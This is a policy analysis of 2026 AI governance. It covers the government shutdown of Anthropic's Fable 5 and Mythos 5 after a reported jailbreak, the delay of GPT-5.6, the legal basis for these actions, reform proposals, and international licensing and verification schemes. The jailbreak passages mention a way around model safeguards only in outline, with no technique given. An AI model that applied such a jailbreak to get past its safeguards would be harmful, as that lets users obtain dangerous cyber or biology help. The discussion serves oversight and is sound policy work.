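In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order to create a security review of AI models before their release. He compared the review to the FDA's drug approval process (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Later that month, the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then abruptly cancelled it. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had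 campaigned against the draft overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). President Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to count, so a model that was dangerous only because of its skill in biology would not be covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether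 a model meets the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the threshold.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use that section to create a licence, but agencies keep their powers under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

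### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that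 the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said it had seen the technique expose a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

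After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It reported that every other model it tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and when Rasser wrote in late July, it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

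On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and compute for their research. Anthropic says testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.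 Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what the government had required for the partial clearance.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

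OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people defending computer networks. After CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It is unclear which of these changes mattered to officials.

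When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI had agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown what could happen to a company that refused one. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway, S&P Global (2026) reported.

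### Compared with an FDA decision

| | FDA approval of a drug | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Set by statute and explained in public guidance | None published; the NSA's threshold is classified |
| Evidence | The company's full trial results | Another company's report on Fable 5; CAISI's tests and private talks for GPT-5.6 |
| Reasons | A letter to the company listing what is missing | Legal citations but no technical details for Fable 5; no formal decision on GPT-5.6 |
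| Deadline | A target of six or ten months for a new active ingredient | None; 18 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6 |
| Appeal | A hearing, then federal court | Negotiation, or a lawsuit with uncertain prospects |

Fable 5 was already on the market, so the June order is more fairly compared with the health secretary's power to suspend a dangerous drug immediately than with drug approval. After such a suspension, the drug's maker gets an expedited hearing. An AI emergency may also require action within hours, so the order's speed is easier to defend than the government's later silence about its reasons. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He also said that such a letter did not need the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application gets.

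Both delays were shorter than the 30 days in Trump's order. But a company can plan for a 30-day review, and Anthropic's customers had no warning before they lost a product they were already using.

### Whether the government had the power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

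If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, export law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal framework plausible and thinks it applies most clearly to model weights. But customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not a release. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory might send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. The essay's counterexample is object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules do not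 treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code.

Another theory is that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology, for instance if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. This would support a ban on particular answers better than a ban on all foreign use. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far. The order's legal basis was therefore fairly strong for foreign employees who could handle the weights, but weak for ordinary users.

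Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in a Washington federal court on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and claimed "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). One of its arguments relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser calls the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February decision against Trump's emergency tariffs. The FDA lost an early case of this kind in 2000, when the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given it power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in 2009.

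MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency. The Export Control Reform Act is an obstacle to that claim because it exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules of judicial review. Legion can still argue that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. But the government lifted the controls a week after the suit began, which may have left the court with no controls to cancel. No ruling is known.

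Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law, but the First Amendment would limit what the law could do. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an official order stopping speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proving in court that the film is not protected speech. In FDA review, by contrast, the drug company bears the burden of proof and waits months for a decision.

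An FDA-style approval law could be unconstitutional if a model's answers or the publication of its weights count as protected speech. The question is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A threat to national security strengthens the government's case, but courts have rarely ruled on how much. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Legion argues more narrowly that Fable 5 falls under an exemption for "informational materials" in the law on emergency economic powers.

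### Safety or retaliation

The June order came during a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the Commerce Department issued the June order, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated and wrote that every day proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company.

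Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's conduct. In August, a judge in California called its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on a parallel designation made under a different law (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case concerned the export order.

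The evidence that the order itself was retaliation is circumstantial. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, asks whether officials would have done the same after a call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The delay of GPT-5.6 is evidence against retaliation, since the administration also held back a model from Anthropic's main rival because of what it could do. Outsiders could judge this better if Commerce had published its technical reasons.

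### What critics want instead

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI because it would invite regulatory capture and political favouritism. But Londoño (2026), *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, suggests that the informal system may be worse. The FDA at least follows an established process, must decide on technical grounds, and answers to Congress. The White House could restrict a model without publishing a standard or its reasons, and companies had no clear way to appeal. Londoño wants Congress to write a law limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulator.

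Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, would create an independent agency with CAISI as its technical core. Every frontier model would get a 30-day review before release, mostly in parallel with the developer's own tests. In an emergency, the agency would take 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order, but it would have to publish a written determination within 30 days. Its remedies would rise with the danger:

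| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for misuse | Narrower access and more logging |
| A dangerous ability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The June jailbreak belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account and in one of the last two by Sacks's. A scale of remedies would not have settled that dispute, so the agency would need testers whom both sides trusted. The 72-hour limit seems very short, since developers spend months probing their models. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking one claim against results it already had from the pre-release review.

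Rasser's plan puts the burden of proof on the government, and restrictions lapse if the government misses its deadlines. This is a much weaker control than the FDA's, because a model with uncertain risks would still go on sale. Sexton, writing for the centre-left think tank Third Way, comes closer to the FDA's approach and would bar models that fail a compulsory review, which CAISI or government-licensed private auditors could run. Yet Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, which is hard to reconcile with barring models that fail.

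Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would focus on the developer's safety practices. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes binding federal minimum standards for companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies, including their internal use of AI. Officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. An extension would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

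Under that rule, the 12 June order would have expired on the evening of 15 June, or the government would have had to go to court and later produce its evidence. This plan also resembles the procedure in *Freedman* because it requires officials to go to court, so it may be safer against a First Amendment challenge than Sexton's plan.

### CAISI's staff and money

All of these reviews would need more testers than the government has. Rasser reports that CAISI has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, which fits Sexton's figure of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart spends about ten times as much. CAISI has nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

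If each review takes 30 people two months, CAISI's entire staff could review six models a year, while five developers might release 20. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. Sexton wants at least $100 million.

A small testing unit needs help from the companies it tests. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests to answer questions, and Anthropic has offered the government both staff and compute. This help gives testers knowledge that only the developer has, but it also makes them depend on the developer's goodwill more closely than the FDA depends on user fees. Rasser would fund the agency through Congress instead of industry fees and give its leaders fixed terms. At present, the commerce secretary can remove CAISI's leaders at any time.

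### A common scale for jailbreaks

Even well-funded testers would need to agree on how to measure a jailbreak. Anthropic said that when Fable 5 returned, AI companies had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic had started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could obtain the technique.

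If Anthropic's tests were right, the June technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, officials and the company would at least have had the same questions to answer. But the scale would not bind the government. The companies writing it also include the one whose model Commerce had restricted and the one whose researchers found the jailbreak.

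## Combining national licensing with international verification

A government can license its own AI companies, as the FDA approves drugs, and also let foreign inspectors check that it keeps its promises to other governments, as most countries do with nuclear material. In nuclear power, national regulators already license the reactors while IAEA inspectors check the fuel. This supports the argument that governments don't have to choose between the two models.

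But international verification wouldn't automatically show whether national licensing was being enforced. If Washington licensed American models and Beijing licensed Chinese ones, neither government would know whether the other's regulator ever refused anything. Inspectors counting chips in both countries couldn't tell them, because a chip count reveals little about what a model can do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes two possible remedies. An international body could monitor national regulators, as already happens in aviation and shipping, or it could detect and inspect large data centres itself, somewhat as the IAEA does with nuclear sites.

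### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) give a detailed version of the less intrusive remedy in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to license companies.

A developer would need a licence for each model above a compute threshold, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested level. Before training, it would tell its national regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The regulator would also control access to the finished model. Any company that trains large models would need a separate company licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third kind of licence. Their operators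 would have to report the chips they bought and refuse computing power to unlicensed developers, so a company without the first two licences would struggle to find anywhere to train.

The international organisation would then check whether each country had put the agreed standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and judges countries on both their laws and 11 practical outcomes. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the country would still impose any penalties.

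Countries would want the certificate because trade with members would depend on it. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In a stricter version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather another bore the cost. If the bans were already law, a government would have to change the law to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues concede that the stricter version would be harder to launch and might collapse if a few important markets left.

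### A company that might move

Suppose country A is certified, country B has no AI law, and a company in A wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. At the rate used earlier, training would take about 2,900 H100 chips running for 100 days, so the model, the company and the data centre all require licences. Testing, security and delay cost the company $60 million a year, all of which it could avoid by moving to B.

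The company has sales of $600 million a year and keeps 30 per cent as profit. If it moves, it loses its customers in certified countries. Moving therefore pays only when:

cost of licensing > profit margin × share of sales in certified countries × total sales

If certified countries account for 80 per cent of sales, moving would save the company $60 million and lose it $144 million in profit, so it stays. If they account for 25 per cent, it would lose only $45 million, so it moves. The break-even share is one third. For a company with ten times the sales and the same licensing costs, the break-even share is about 3 per cent. A small group of countries could therefore keep the largest developers from leaving more easily than small ones, if it included some of their customers.

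Keeping its headquarters in A and training the model in B would not help the company, because the import rule depends on where the model was trained. The company would also need chips, and if the members banned chip exports to B, it would have to smuggle them in, buy them from a country outside the scheme or rent those already in B.

The rule would also affect other businesses in B. A software firm there that used the company's model could no longer sell its products in A. If it switched to a model from a certified country, the company would lose customers even in its new home country. To regain the trade, B's government would pass a licensing law, either set up a regulator or ask the international organisation to do the monitoring, and apply for certification.

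The example works because B has a small market and no chip industry of its own. It also assumes that customs officers in A can tell which AI went into a product. Trager and colleagues mention that the timber trade deals with a similar problem by tracing certified wood through every owner. Code written with a forbidden model looks like any other code, so A would have to rely on suppliers' records and audits.

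### How aviation joins the two functions

National authorities such as the FAA license airlines, pilots and aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards, audits how well each of its 193 member states oversees its industry, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ban an airline, but the FAA also assesses foreign regulators and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's regulator falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related policies.

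ICAO also helps countries improve. After an audit found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO sent staff, and experts came from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train Kyrgyz officials. ICAO later declared the concern resolved. The EU, which had barred all Kyrgyz airlines since 2006, kept its ban, so the audit set a minimum and the regulator of a large market could still require more.

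Trager and colleagues point out that airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Most of that period is weak evidence that audits improve safety, because ICAO made them compulsory only in 1999, and engines, navigation and training improved greatly in the meantime.

The system has failed in two ways that matter for AI. In 2020, after an airliner crashed in Karachi, Pakistan's aviation minister announced that more than 260 of the country's 860 pilots might have had someone else sit their exams. Investigators later cleared some of them. The national authority had issued the licences, and periodic audits of that authority had not stopped the cheating. The EU and the United States soon restricted Pakistani airlines, but passengers had been flying with these pilots for years.

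The 737 MAX crashes exposed the opposite weakness, because the regulator at fault, the FAA, was the most respected one. Other countries had largely relied on its approval of the aircraft. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and Europe and many others followed before the FAA did. National regulators could quickly stop relying on the FAA's approval, which ICAO had no power to do for them. An AI scheme that made members accept each other's licences without exception would lose that protection.

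### Inspecting private chemical plants

Chemical weapons control goes further, because international inspectors enter private factories. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can be converted to mustard gas in one step. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that handles more than a tonne of it a year must declare this to a national authority, which passes the declaration to the OPCW. If the plant handles more than ten tonnes, OPCW inspectors can visit at 48 hours' notice to check that its equipment and records match the declaration. National law requires the company to let them in and makes violations a crime.

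Since 2000 the convention has also barred its members from selling thiodiglycol and similar chemicals to countries outside it. The prospect of this ban helped to win over American industry, which estimated before the US Senate voted in 1997 that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. A mechanism close to the one in the example of countries A and B thus worked on a very large country.

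Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out only about 240 industrial inspections a year across some 5,000 sites, so an average plant could expect a visit about once in 20 years, though the riskiest plants were inspected much more often. Its lists of chemicals also have gaps. Chlorine is left off because it is so common, but Syrian government forces dropped barrels of it on towns.

Syria is the clearest failure. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors saw removed and destroyed. In 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, a nerve agent it was supposed to have given up. The OPCW's authority over factories was little use because the government responsible for enforcing the rules was hiding the weapons. Cooperation improved only after that government fell. The OPCW's members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026,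 according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September, OPCW inspectors had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

Such work also needs steady government funding. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

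### The diplomatic plans of 2026

None of the main diplomatic plans of 2026 would combine licensing and inspection in this way. In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, lists safety benchmarks, shared risk information, and coordination on high-risk uses. In 2023, OpenAI had wanted an authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. In July, Altman called for a US-led forum of governments and technical experts. Chesterman and Hall complain that his article did not mention the United Nations.

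Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the compact: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The independent checks could develop into inspections, but the announcement does not say who would appoint the experts or what would happen if they found a problem.

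Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, made a broader appeal in September in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Their two precedents involve very different powers, since the IAEA inspects, while the World Health Organization mostly issues rules and advice and needs a government's consent to investigate an outbreak. Robinson had earlier asked for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders that she then chaired.

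The UN's process began in July with a two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which brought together governments, companies, academics and campaigners (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). A separate scientific panel, which like the Dialogue cannot make rules, assesses the evidence and warned in September that safeguards were "unravelling".

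| Plan | Inspect? | License? | Set standards? | Convene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's US-led body | Not in the reported plan | Not in the reported plan | Yes, safety benchmarks | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | Possibly, through independent experts | No | Yes | Yes, through the G20 |
| Robinson and Üzümcü | The nuclear precedent does | Neither precedent does | Yes, and Robinson wants them to be binding | Yes |
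| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | No | No | No | Yes |

The September statement by 21 countries and the European Commission came closest to combining national licensing with international verification, but it asked other governments only to consider an international body.

The UN could become more ambitious on AI after António Guterres steps down. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that one candidate to succeed him wants AI regulated like nuclear weapons. Member states would still have to agree. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week that other leaders asked for stronger controls. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

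### Rivals and their secrets

Rival countries should accept international certification of their regulators more readily than international inspection of their companies. The United States and China would each inspect their own laboratories, so fewer foreigners would see valuable code. Trager and colleagues regard this as one of the design's main advantages over an IAEA for AI.

The same arrangement makes the results less believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to inspecting lifts, and said a sign showing that the owner of the house had done the inspection might be less credible than one from an outside inspector. If the Chinese regulator licensed a powerful model, American officials would want to know how thoroughly it had examined the model. An auditor could read the regulator's procedures and count its staff, but could not judge the decision without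 seeing the tests.

For the most powerful models, foreign inspectors could use chip records to confirm that every large training run had a licence, while national regulators judged the models themselves. Inspectors would detect a secret run at a declared site without learning how the model worked, but they would not detect a licence that a regulator had granted too easily.

Even writing the standards could reveal secrets. If an American company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the threshold of 10^24 FLOP should fall to 10^23, but American officials could not explain why without telling their rivals that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA handles intelligence from its members, with private briefings for the director general and a few staff, though they expect this to help only in some cases. Other tests, such as checking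 whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack, need fewer secrets.

The five permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to run. They have less in common on AI rules, since a strict standard might hold back one country's companies more than another's. They all want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so rules for that look like the easiest to agree on. Military AI would stay outside the scheme.

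### Certificates for political reasons

The trade ban is strongest against countries that matter little to AI. If the United States failed its assessment, other members would have to stop buying products made with American AI. Most of them could not afford to, so the assessors would come under heavy pressure to pass the country with the most capable models. China has a huge home market and makes its own chips, so exclusion would hurt it less than it would hurt a country with neither.

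The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues consider a similar rule for an international AI organisation. Such a rule might persuade the leading countries to join, but it would also give them influence over how the organisation judges them.

Publishing each assessment in full, with scores, would let a government that distrusted a certificate set stricter requirements for its own market, as the EU did with Kyrgyz airlines. Countries respond to this kind of grading. The share complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But a country can improve its grade without reducing money laundering, and an AI body could likewise end up rewarding well-written laws that nobody enforced.

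### Models without a border

Open-weight models weaken the trade ban because their developers do not have to sell anything. If the company in the example moved to B and published its weights, people in A could download them the same day, and A could not recall the copies.

A certified country could cause the same problem. If country A's regulator approved an open-weight release, uncertified countries would get the model regardless of members' export rules. Trager and colleagues describe a licence that includes measures against unauthorised copying and harmful retraining, and a developer who gives the weights away can hardly comply. Members would have to decide whether to forbid open release above some level of danger or exempt it and accept a large gap in the rules. Strict rules would at least delay dangerous releases by developers in member countries, giving others time to repair software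 flaws or prepare for misuse.

### National law first, or a treaty first

Britain has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense for a country that buys most of its frontier AI from abroad. Common rules would prevent companies from moving to countries with laxer ones, and would spare governments from rewriting incompatible laws later. A treaty could also restrain governments, which no product licence can do. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, say that international legal work is urgent because of the industry's own warnings.

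But governments may not agree to a treaty with effective powers until there is a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. In 2023 Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle, within six months of a summit, the structure of the organisation they proposed, but more than three years later it does not exist.

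A statement by Aguirre, who heads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, calls on every country to start licensing AI systems immediately, both before development and before release, and to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. A national regulator would learn which tests work, and an international body would then have something to certify. But a country acting alone bears the whole burden of being strict, and developers may leave if the country is small.

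Aviation regulation began with national licensing. The United States started licensing pilots and aircraft under a 1926 law, governments agreed on common standards in 1944, the FAA began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, and ICAO audits became compulsory in 1999. Each stage built on working institutions, but the process took 73 years. Chemical weapons control began with a treaty that required members to pass national laws afterwards. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, only about three fifths of members had laws covering all its basic requirements.

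A coalition could shorten the wait. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could begin, and that their trade rules would push others to join. Chesterman and Hall also favour a coalition, and would let Britain, France, India, Japan and similar countries start without the United States and China. These countries could agree on tests and reporting at once. Based on the figures in the example, they might also hold the largest companies to their rules, since those companies would lose a lot of profit by leaving. But the coalition could use chip exports as leverage only if the few governments that control the supply cooperated.

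National law looks like the better starting point, because one legislature can act on its own and a treaty would need national regulators anyway. But the wording of a national law could make a later treaty harder. Congress's 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Other countries could cite these exceptions to justify their own. An AI licensing law could avoid this problem by requiring companies to keep test results and compute records in a form that a foreign auditor could check, and by allowing the regulator to share them under a future agreement.
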